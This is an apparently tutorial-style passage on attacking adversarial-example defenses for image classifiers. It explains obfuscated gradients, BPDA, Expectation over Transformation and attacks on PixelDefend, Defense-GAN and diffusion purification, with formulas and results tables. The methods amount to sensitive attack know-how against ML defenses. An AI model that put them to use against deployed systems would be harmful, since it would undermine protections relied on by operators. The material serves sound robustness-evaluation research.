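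The paper by Guo and colleagues fits the rule less well than some others, because they mainly tested attackers who had the network's parameters but did not know about the defense. Against these attackers, averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each image kept accuracy at 40% to 60%, when the most they could expect was 76%. Their claim of white-box robustness rested largely on an argument about gradients, that an informed attacker would have difficulty too because their best transformations are random and not differentiable.

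Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept to the distance measure and the limit on perturbation size that each defense's designers had chosen. An attacker who exceeds that limit can nearly always succeed, so they had to stay within it to show that the original claims were wrong. They assumed an attacker who knows the network and the defense completely but can't predict the defense's random choices. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the full test set and accepted any wrong label. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 random images and aimed for a randomly chosen label, because mistaking one breed of dog for another is a minor error. They ran gradient descent until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

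The seven defenses with obfuscated gradients work as follows:

- Thermometer encoding, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros.
- Guo and colleagues transform the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean images.
- A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) examines how far an image is from its neighbors.
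- Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, switches off a random selection of neurons, with probabilities that depend on how active they are.
- Random resizing and padding changes the size of the image slightly and adds a border of random width.
- PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to replace the input with a similar image that looks more like the training data.

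The remaining two, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues and cascade adversarial training by Taesik Na and colleagues, showed no sign of obfuscated gradients.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Image transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
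| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| SAP | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

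An L∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8 brightness steps out of 256. The L2 figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel. The L2 figure for image transformations is uncertain because the study's text gives 0.05 but its table gives 0.005. Designers had combined some of these defenses with adversarial training, but the table shows how each performed alone.

### How the designers had tested

According to the slides, most of the papers devoted about half their length to evaluation. Many of the designers had also considered an informed attacker, but they drew the wrong conclusions when an attack failed or looked too difficult. Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP with a single gradient step. PixelDefend's designers doubted that anyone could attack the whole system at once, because its gradients vanished and the computation was slow.

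The tests of random resizing and padding covered attackers with several levels of knowledge. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, calculated that their defense could resize and pad an image in 12,528 ways. They tried Carlini and Wagner's attack on the Inception-v3 network, using only images that the network classified correctly without the defense. When the attacker did not know about the defense, the defended network kept 96.9% accuracy. It kept 97.4% when the attacker knew about the defense but prepared for only one fixed pattern of resizing and padding. Preparing for 21 patterns together brought accuracy down to 62.9%.

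This already suggested that more patterns would help the attacker. An attacker doesn't need to prepare for every pattern, which Xie and colleagues thought was "computationally impossible" and might not work anyway. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew a few at random at each step, and accuracy fell to zero. The lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had obtained for Inception-v3 was 32.8%, against FGSM with a budget of 10 brightness steps, larger than the new attack's.

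A version of the defense that included adversarial training had also come second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. According to Xie and colleagues, the organizers ran every entry on the adversarial images from 156 attacks. Nobody had made those images for this defense, so the ranking is weak evidence of how it would do against an adaptive attack.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The LID detector is the odd one out among the seven. Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed the underlying measure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) to describe the regions in which adversarial examples lie. It compares the distances from an input x to its k nearest neighbors in a batch of clean images:

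LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) )⁻¹

Here rᵢ(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbor. With k = 3, distances of 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 3, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. The value is high when the neighbors are at nearly the same distance, which is typical of points in a space with many dimensions. Ma and colleagues measured distances between the network's internal responses to the images and computed one LID value for each layer. They found higher values for adversarial images than for normal ones and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart.

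They told Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that they did not intend this as a defense, but they had argued that it would be hard to evade. They had also tried an adaptive attack with a loss term that penalized a high LID, and it never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attributes this to the choice of neighbors. The gradient gives a direction relative to the image's current k nearest neighbors, but once the image moves, other images may become its nearest neighbors, and the direction is then wrong. Because the attack had no limit on distortion, its failure should have been a sign that the search was stuck.

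Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found they could ignore the detector altogether, so they didn't repair that attack. They made adversarial examples that the undefended classifier would misclassify with high confidence. Within a budget of 0.015, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. (The 5% in the table, at twice the budget, may also count the images that the detector caught.) Like several of the properties that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017, a high LID therefore seems to be a by-product of certain attacks.

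This complicates the count of seven. Shattered gradients explain why the designers' adaptive attack failed, but the detector could not stop even an oblivious attacker who used a different attack from the ones it was trained on. If it were excluded because its designers never proposed it as a defense, six of the remaining eight would rely on obfuscated gradients, with five completely broken, so the overall result would be much the same.

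### The two defenses that held up

Mądry and colleagues train a network on the worst inputs that an attack can find within the budget. In symbols, they choose the parameters θ that solve

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker tries to maximize the loss in the inner problem, and the designer tries to minimize that maximum in the outer one. No practical method solves the inner problem exactly, so training approximates the solution by running PGD against the current network throughout. PGD takes many steps, which are harder for a network to misdirect than FGSM's single step.

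Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this network's accuracy to 47%, consistent with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. They add that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients recommended in the study. But an attacker can still fool the network more than half the time with perturbations most people would not notice. Earlier work had also found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against an attacker who measures perturbations by another distance.

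Adding the broken defenses to adversarial training did not make it more robust. An adversarially trained network was no more robust with PixelDefend in front than without it, and thermometer encoding made the network less robust. Buckman and colleagues had reported 80% accuracy for adversarial training with thermometer encoding, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. They had trained the network against their own attack, which worked poorly against the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a better attack.

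In cascade adversarial training, Na and colleagues train one network and run an iterative attack on it. They add the resulting examples to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on single-step examples that take little compute to generate. This defense survived for a different reason: they had tested it with Carlini and Wagner's strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The new evaluation found 15%. The method of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70% accuracy at that budget.

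In this study, "broken" thus refers to the accuracy claimed for a defense as much as to the network itself. PixelDefend counts as completely broken with 9% accuracy at 0.031 because its designers had reported 46%. Cascade training counts as intact with 15% at half that budget because its designers had measured it properly. It may well be the less robust of the two under other circumstances.

### Corrections and replies

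The study's findings depended partly on reconstructed defenses, because only four of the nine groups had released complete source code when the study appeared. SAP's designers were among those who had not. In their slides, Athalye and Carlini explain that they first reproduced the original results against the original, weaker attacks and then showed their own results to the designers. They acknowledge that they could still have made mistakes, and point to their public code.

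In 2020, Dhillon and Carlini published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, which reports a flaw in the 2018 reconstruction of stochastic activation pruning (SAP) that made the defense artificially weak. The 2018 attack is not effective against a correct version, but a new attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original verdict on SAP was therefore right, although the evidence for it was flawed, and for two years anyone who relied on the published attack would have been testing a different defense.

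Guo and colleagues replied that their defense might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilds an image from patches. The study mentions this possibility in a footnote but does not test it. The reply assumes a weaker attacker than the study does, so it does not change the result for an attacker with full knowledge of the defense.

### What one conference can show

Nine defenses are too few to show how common obfuscated gradients were. Seven of the nine had them, but even if the nine had been a random sample of all white-box defenses, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 40% to 97%. The sample was also not random, since all nine came from papers accepted at one conference. Reviewers may prefer papers with impressive robustness figures, which a defense that masks gradients easily produces, so the share could be higher among accepted papers than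 among defenses in general.

Accepted papers are, however, the right ones to examine when judging whether peer review caught the problem. ICLR's reviewers missed it in at least six defenses, whose white-box claims were refuted within a few weeks or months of outside scrutiny. The evidence on the two defenses that held up is weaker, because it consists only of attacks that failed to refute their designers' claims.

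Defenses published at other conferences also failed. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to reduce the accuracy of Pixel Deflection, a defense from a leading computer vision conference, to 0%. They attacked the designers' own code, so a faulty reconstruction cannot explain the result. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) described a defense from a top security conference whose accuracy also fell to 0% after he fixed a bug in the evaluation by changing one line of code.

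*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won a best paper award at ICML 2018, another leading machine-learning conference, and its terminology spread. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the definition of obfuscated gradients and the three types as standard terms. A designer who knows these terms can often predict from a defense's structure which gradients will fail, without first running an attack.

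## Attacking defenses that have no usable gradient

When one step of a defense destroys the gradient, the other steps usually still have usable gradients. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) keeps those and replaces only the unusable one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and used it on four of the seven defenses they found to have obfuscated gradients.

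### The algorithm

Software computes an input gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through every step of the model and ends with the loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the derivatives of the steps, from last to first. If the derivative of any step is zero, the product is zero.

Suppose a defense puts a preprocessor g in front of a classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)), and g has no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function ĝ that behaves roughly like g, and then repeats four steps:

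1. Run the current image x through the real g and then through f, and compute the loss.
2. Work backward through f in the usual way, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
3. Multiply this by the derivative of ĝ at x, in place of the derivative of g.
4. Move x a small step in the resulting direction, and project it back into the budget if necessary.

The same procedure works for a non-differentiable layer in the middle of a network. It can also help when the layer is differentiable but its gradient is not very useful for the attack.

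Many preprocessors are meant to remove a perturbation and otherwise leave the image alone, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest choice is then the identity, ĝ(x) = x, whose derivative is 1:

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the undefended classifier's gradient at the result, and applies the step to the image as it was before preprocessing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method against JPEG compression and the reduction in color levels, two of the transformations that Guo and colleagues tested. The software library described in *advertorch v0.1* (2019) has a wrapper for BPDA, and choosing the identity as the approximation takes one line of code.

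The identity version is older than BPDA. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to train networks containing neurons that output only 0 or 1. Such a neuron has zero slope except at its threshold, so gradient descent cannot adjust the parameters that feed into it. They credited Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lectures with the idea of passing the gradient back as if the threshold were the identity function, and named this the straight-through estimator. They called it clearly biased and noted that its sign is guaranteed to be right only with a single layer of such neurons. In their MNIST experiment, it had the lowest test error of the seven methods compared, at 1.39%. An attacker uses the same approximation to adjust pixels instead of parameters.

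### A worked example

Suppose a preprocessor rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.25, and the loss rises with the rounded value. A pixel value of 0.60 rounds to 0.5. Changing it slightly in either direction doesn't change the rounded value, so the true derivative is zero, and an ordinary gradient attack leaves the pixel unchanged.

With the identity as the stand-in, the attacker uses the slope of the loss at the rounded value, 0.5. That slope is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by 0.01 at each step. After two steps the pixel is at 0.62 and still rounds to 0.5, so the loss has not changed. The third step takes it to 0.63, past the threshold of 0.625, so the rounded value jumps to 0.75 and the loss rises.

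An attacker who stopped after two steps without progress would have missed this. The published version of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

The loss usually rises more smoothly for a whole image. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising all of them by 0.01 pushes about 4% of them over a threshold, and the rounded value of each of those pixels jumps by 0.25. The rounded values therefore change by an average of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, the same as under the identity function. The approximation is wrong for almost every individual pixel but right on average, which is why it can work so well on images with thousands of pixels.

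The example also shows that rounding gives little protection. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 cannot move the pixel at 0.60 as far as the threshold. But a change of 0.01 moves a pixel at 0.62 across it, and rounding then magnifies that change to 0.25.

### Why the real defense has to run forward

The attacker uses the stand-in only for the backward pass, because an input that fools the classifier with the stand-in may not fool it with the real defense. In the rounding example, suppose the classifier gives the wrong answer whenever the value it receives is above 0.605. An attacker who replaced rounding with the identity in both passes would reach 0.61 after one step, see a wrong label and stop. The real defense would still round 0.61 to 0.5 and answer correctly.

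Using the identity in both passes removes the defense from the calculation, so the attack becomes an oblivious attack on the undefended classifier, even though the attacker knows about the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

Attacking a stand-in model can work when it makes nearly the same mistakes as the real model, because the attack is then a transfer between two similar networks. Examples of such stand-ins are Brendel and Bethge's softened network and the full-precision version of a quantized network.

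### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks behaving too linearly. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, tried to break this linearity by changing how a network receives its input. They replaced each pixel value x with a row of l ones and zeros:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 is encoded as 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh entry to 1. The encoding's gradient with respect to x is therefore zero almost everywhere. But many pixels lie close to a threshold. If pixel values are spread evenly, a budget of 0.031 can change an entry for about 56% of them.

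Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work, so they designed an attack that searches over the encoded values. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, it left a network with thermometer encoding at 50% accuracy. They then used seven steps of this attack to generate examples for adversarial training. They report that this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

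For BPDA, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding these values up gives the correct encoding, τ. Their paper's formula rounds τ̂ down instead, which would make all ten entries zero. This error does not affect the attack, which uses the real τ in the forward pass and only the slope of τ̂ in the backward pass.

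That slope is 1 for the six entries that are on and 0 for the others, so the attacker adds up the gradients of those six. This is a crude guide because it leaves out the seventh entry, which is the next to change if the pixel gets brighter. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1% with ε = 0.015 and to 0% with ε = 0.031, so the defended network did no better than one without the encoding.

With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Buckman and colleagues' own results had included a warning sign, because a transfer attack did better than their white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced their network's accuracy to 67%. Transfer attacks had also done better than white-box attacks on the networks with masked gradients that Papernot and colleagues tested. A designer could also use BPDA to make the training examples,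 as *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) mentions.

### PixelDefend

Yang Song and colleagues based *PixelDefend* (2017) on the idea that adversarial images are improbable under the distribution of natural images. Their defense uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to each possible value of a pixel based on the pixels before it. PixelDefend goes through the image and picks probable values within a fixed distance of the original ones. The result approximates the most probable image near the input, and an unmodified classifier then labels it.

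A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the choice of each one can affect all the later choices, so Song and colleagues doubted that anyone could differentiate through the whole procedure. They reported 46% accuracy with ε = 0.031.

With BPDA, the attacker does not have to differentiate through the long chain. PixelDefend can change each pixel only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can replace g with the identity on the backward pass. The attacker still has to run the slow purification forward at every step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this attack to reduce accuracy to 9% on a classifier that scored 95% on clean images. They did not attack exactly the system that Song and colleagues had tested, because they used a newer generative model, PixelCNN++, for which a trained version was available. The difference probably matters little, since the attack does not depend on the details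 of the generative model.

### Reparameterization and Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, has a similar aim but uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. To classify x, the defense searches for the code whose image is closest to x and gives that image to the classifier:

z* = the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖₂

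answer = f(G(z*))

The search runs gradient descent from several random starting points. G is meant to produce only realistic digits, so an adversarial perturbation should disappear. Samangouei and colleagues tested this by differentiating through every step of the search. Their attack had no limit on distortion, but it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. As with the LID detector, the failure of an unlimited attack suggests that the gradient did not give the attack a useful direction.

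To reparameterize the problem, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defense leaves its outputs unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The whole system then computes f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the loop has dropped out. For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice for h is the generator itself. If the image is already one that G can produce, the closest image that G can produce is the same image. The attacker therefore minimizes

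‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

over z, where ℓ is the loss on the logits from Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack. The gradient passes through G only once.

In theory, this defeats the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for every image using 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute each. The mean distortion (L2 distance divided by the 784 pixels) was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. The classifier therefore misclassifies some realistic digits that are close to the real ones, so the reasoning behind Defense-GAN fails.

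In practice, the attack did not work on Defense-GAN. The search for z* is only approximate, so it returns a slightly different image even when the input is exactly G(z). A minimum-norm attack produces an image barely past the boundary between two classes, so a small shift can move the image back across.

They therefore used BPDA with the identity function, as they had for PixelDefend. The attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy, with a distortion of up to 0.0051. This corresponds to a total L2 distance of about 4.0, slightly more than the 3.81 at which, in Carlini and Wagner's detector tests, people began to notice changes. In the slides for their 2018 talk, they offered Defense-GAN as a challenge to other researchers.

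Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met the challenge in a version of their paper from July 2019. They kept the search over latent codes but required the adversarial image to stay adversarial when it shifted slightly:

maximize over z the average of ℓ′( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ) over random noise τ

subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here ℓ′ measures how far the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one, and σ sets the size of the shift. The attack averages over 100 random draws of the noise at each step, so it looks for an image well inside a region with the wrong label, where the exact endpoint of the defense's search does not matter.

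This reduced accuracy to 3% under the same budget and with the defense settings that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used. Samangouei and colleagues' original settings were harder to attack because their search took only 200 steps, compared with 20,000, and its results varied more from run to run. Jalal and colleagues then tried several larger values of σ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. Much of the robustness that survived in 2018 had therefore come from an inaccurate search, nearly the opposite of the designers' explanation.

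### When the stand-in is too poor

BPDA can fail because the defense is robust or because the stand-in is bad. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found a clear case of a bad stand-in in the evaluation of Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defense that applies many image transformations in random order. BaRT's designers had reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so the designers had trained small neural networks to imitate them and used these networks as stand-ins.

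Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense because the original code was not public, and tested it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with ε = 16/255. One version used only transformations that have exact gradients, to measure how much the stand-ins weakened the attack. Both versions had about 88% accuracy without an attack. The table gives their accuracy after 40 steps of PGD, averaged over random transformations.

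| Gradient used by the attacker | Differentiable transformations only | Nearly all transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks for most transformations | 65% | 52% |
| Identity for all | 41% | 36% |
| Exact for all | 26% | Not available |
| Exact where available, trained networks elsewhere | Not needed | 25% |

The trained stand-ins were far worse than exact gradients and even worse than the identity. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in network could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, but a transformation such as cropping can move a pixel much farther in an image 224 pixels wide. The training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks were trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. Finally, the backward pass multiplies the derivatives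 of all the transformations, so one bad stand-in can spoil the whole gradient.

The identity has a similar problem with large transformations. If a defense shifts an image by 30 pixels, the identity places each part of the gradient 30 pixels away from the input pixel it belongs to. The condition g(x) ≈ x fails, even though the shifted image would look nearly the same to a person.

Another difficult case is the defense in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), which runs an adversarial attack on each incoming image before classifying it. That attack uses a sign function and a projection onto a perturbation budget. Neither is differentiable, and the projection has no obvious smooth replacement. The paper tests the defense against BPDA, using smoothed operations in one version and the identity in another. The smoothed version found adversarial examples when the defense took too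 few steps. Its failure against longer runs is weak evidence of robustness, because a longer chain of approximations also gives the attacker a worse gradient.

Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that attackers should use exact gradients wherever they exist, and that designers of random-transformation defenses should use only differentiable transformations. In their own defense, they replaced the non-differentiable transformations with smooth alternatives. This makes a new defense easier to test, but it does not help test an existing defense built around a non-differentiable step. An attacker who cannot find a good stand-in for that step can still use transferred examples or a gradient-free search.

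Attackers still use the identity when an exact gradient exists but is impractical to compute. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls BPDA a popular adaptive attack on defenses that clean images with a diffusion model. The attack treats the cleaning step as the identity because computing the full gradient through the model takes a great deal of time and memory. On the differentiable version of BaRT, the same approximation made accuracy look 15 percentage points higher than exact gradients did.

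## Attacking defenses that use randomness

When a defense uses randomness, even an exact gradient can mislead the attacker, because the defense will use different random values when it classifies the finished image. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore searches for an image that fools the classifier on average over all the random values the defense might use.

### Objects that stay adversarial from many viewpoints

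EOT did not begin as an attack on defenses. Adversarial images often stopped working once someone printed them and photographed them from a different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore treated the angle, lighting and camera noise as a random transformation t and searched for an image x′ that solves

maximize the average of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ] over random t

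The first term is the log-probability of the target class after the transformation. The second penalizes visible differences from the original, measured in a color space where the distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look to people.

They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% correct for the original photographs.

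The same method works on the surface pattern of a three-dimensional model. For a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant, so it has a simple gradient. Across 200 pairings of a 3D model with a target label, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of simulated views. Athalye and colleagues then printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. Athalye and colleagues also noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a randomized defense could in principle provide some protection.

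### The gradient of an average

In an attack on a defense, t stands for the defense's own random choices, and the usual budget replaces the distance term. The attacker maximizes the average loss, whose gradient is

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) ]

where E is the average over t. With two equally likely transformations, this is the ordinary sum rule: the derivative of ½L₁ + ½L₂ is half of one derivative plus half of the other. The attacker can therefore draw a few transformations at random, compute a gradient for each and average the results.

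Suppose that, for one pixel, the two transformations give gradients of +3 and −1. The mean is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. An attacker who samples one transformation per step gets the wrong sign half the time. PGD uses only the sign, so it brightens and darkens the pixel equally often and makes no progress on average, however many steps it takes. With ten samples per step, the mean is negative only if +3 comes up at most twice, which happens about 5.5% of the time.

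Averaging ten gradient samples is not always enough. If the gradient is equally likely to be +3 or −2.8, its mean is +0.1, but the average of ten samples has the wrong sign 38% of the time. In the experiments in *DRIFT* (2025) on a defense with random components, raising the number of samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy at every budget tested, by about 6 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and 19 at 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples accounted for 6 of the 19 points, so 20 may still have been too few.

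### Random resizing, padding and pruning

Xie and colleagues ruled out testing an attack on all 12,528 patterns of their random resizing and padding. Their strongest tests used 21 fixed patterns and 500 images.

EOT can average gradients over a random sample of patterns instead of going through all of them. The error of that average depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker draws, and hardly at all on the total number of patterns. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attack on 21 patterns overfitted to them. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step, which is why it could reduce accuracy to 0%.

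Against stochastic activation pruning (SAP), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner added up ten gradients per step, each computed with a new random selection of neurons switched off. They also had to stop the backward pass from dividing by numbers close to zero, which made the gradient explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, but these results came from a flawed reconstruction of SAP that Dhillon and Carlini later corrected. Adding up gradients is only an approximation for SAP, because the probabilities of its random choices depend on the image and the sum rule above assumes that they do not.

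### Counting success when the output varies

A randomized defense may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so a tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. The table shows how often an image would count as a successful attack under four rules, given its chance of being misclassified on each run.

| Chance of a wrong label per run | Wrong on a single run | Wrong ten times out of ten | Wrong at least six times out of ten | Wrong at least once in ten |
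|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | About 0% | About 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 38% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 99.8% | About 100% |

The hardest rule for the attacker counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong in all ten of ten runs, so success under this rule is useful for refuting a claim of robustness. Even under this rule, random resizing and padding had 0% accuracy, and SAP had less than 10% at ε = 0.031.

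The opposite rule, one wrong answer in ten, can count an unaltered image as a successful attack if the defense is slightly unreliable. *Stochastic Security* (2020) calls it unsound to declare an attack successful on the basis of too few runs, and proposes to treat the average output as the classifier:

F(x) = the average of f(T(x)) over the defense's random choices T

F always gives the same answer for the same image, and a tester can estimate it by running the defense many times. F is the right measure only if the defense itself averages its outputs. If the defense runs once per image and attackers can resubmit an image until it is misclassified, F understates the risk from an image that the defense gets wrong in one run out of ten.

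### Random choices and missing gradients together

The five image transformations that Guo and colleagues tested call for different attacks. Random cropping and rescaling is differentiable, so EOT alone is enough. JPEG compression and the reduction in color levels are not random and need only BPDA. The other two need both methods. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction, and the other, called quilting, uses patches of clean images.

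To combine the methods, the attacker transforms the image n times with new random choices, computes the classifier's gradient at each result and averages:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = tᵢ(x)

The attacker uses BPDA to handle the missing derivative of tᵢ, substituting the identity, and EOT to handle the average. Even the strongest of these defenses, which had kept more than 60% accuracy in the designers' tests, fell to 0% when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked it at the smallest budget the designers had considered. The attacker needs to know only how the defense makes its random choices, though Guo and colleagues had thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker could not see the choices themselves.

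Simple transformations still fail in this way. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses for AI agents that view web shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. An adaptive attack reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but for each defense the intervals under the two attacks do not overlap.

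### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a defense called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The defense adds noise to the image, and a diffusion model then removes it in many steps, with more random draws along the way. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Adding noise provably brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but too much noise erases what the image shows, so the designer has to find a compromise.

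On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 81.40% accuracy against BPDA combined with EOT, and 70.64% against AutoAttack with 20 samples per step. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. Ordinary backpropagation through all the denoising steps would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method for AutoAttack. This method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, and it is accurate only if the numerical solver is accurate.

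One of their own experiments could have raised doubts. A denoising procedure that used much less randomness had slightly higher accuracy on clean images but only 39.86% accuracy under attack. They concluded that randomness made the defense more robust, but it might also have been weakening the attack.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) approximated the purifier with fewer denoising steps so that they could backpropagate through it directly. PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples per step then reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defense that uses the input image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

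BPDA performs badly here because the identity function is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that JPEG compression and blurring leave a clean image nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure considerably. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured the L2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the clean originals. Purification increased this distance from about 1.1 to 3.6, so the purifier does not work by restoring the original image.

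In Lee and Kim's tests, AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues had found AutoAttack ineffective against random transformations too. They point out that an attacker needs only one misclassification against a deterministic model, but should maximize the expected loss against a random one.

### Exact gradients and remaining errors

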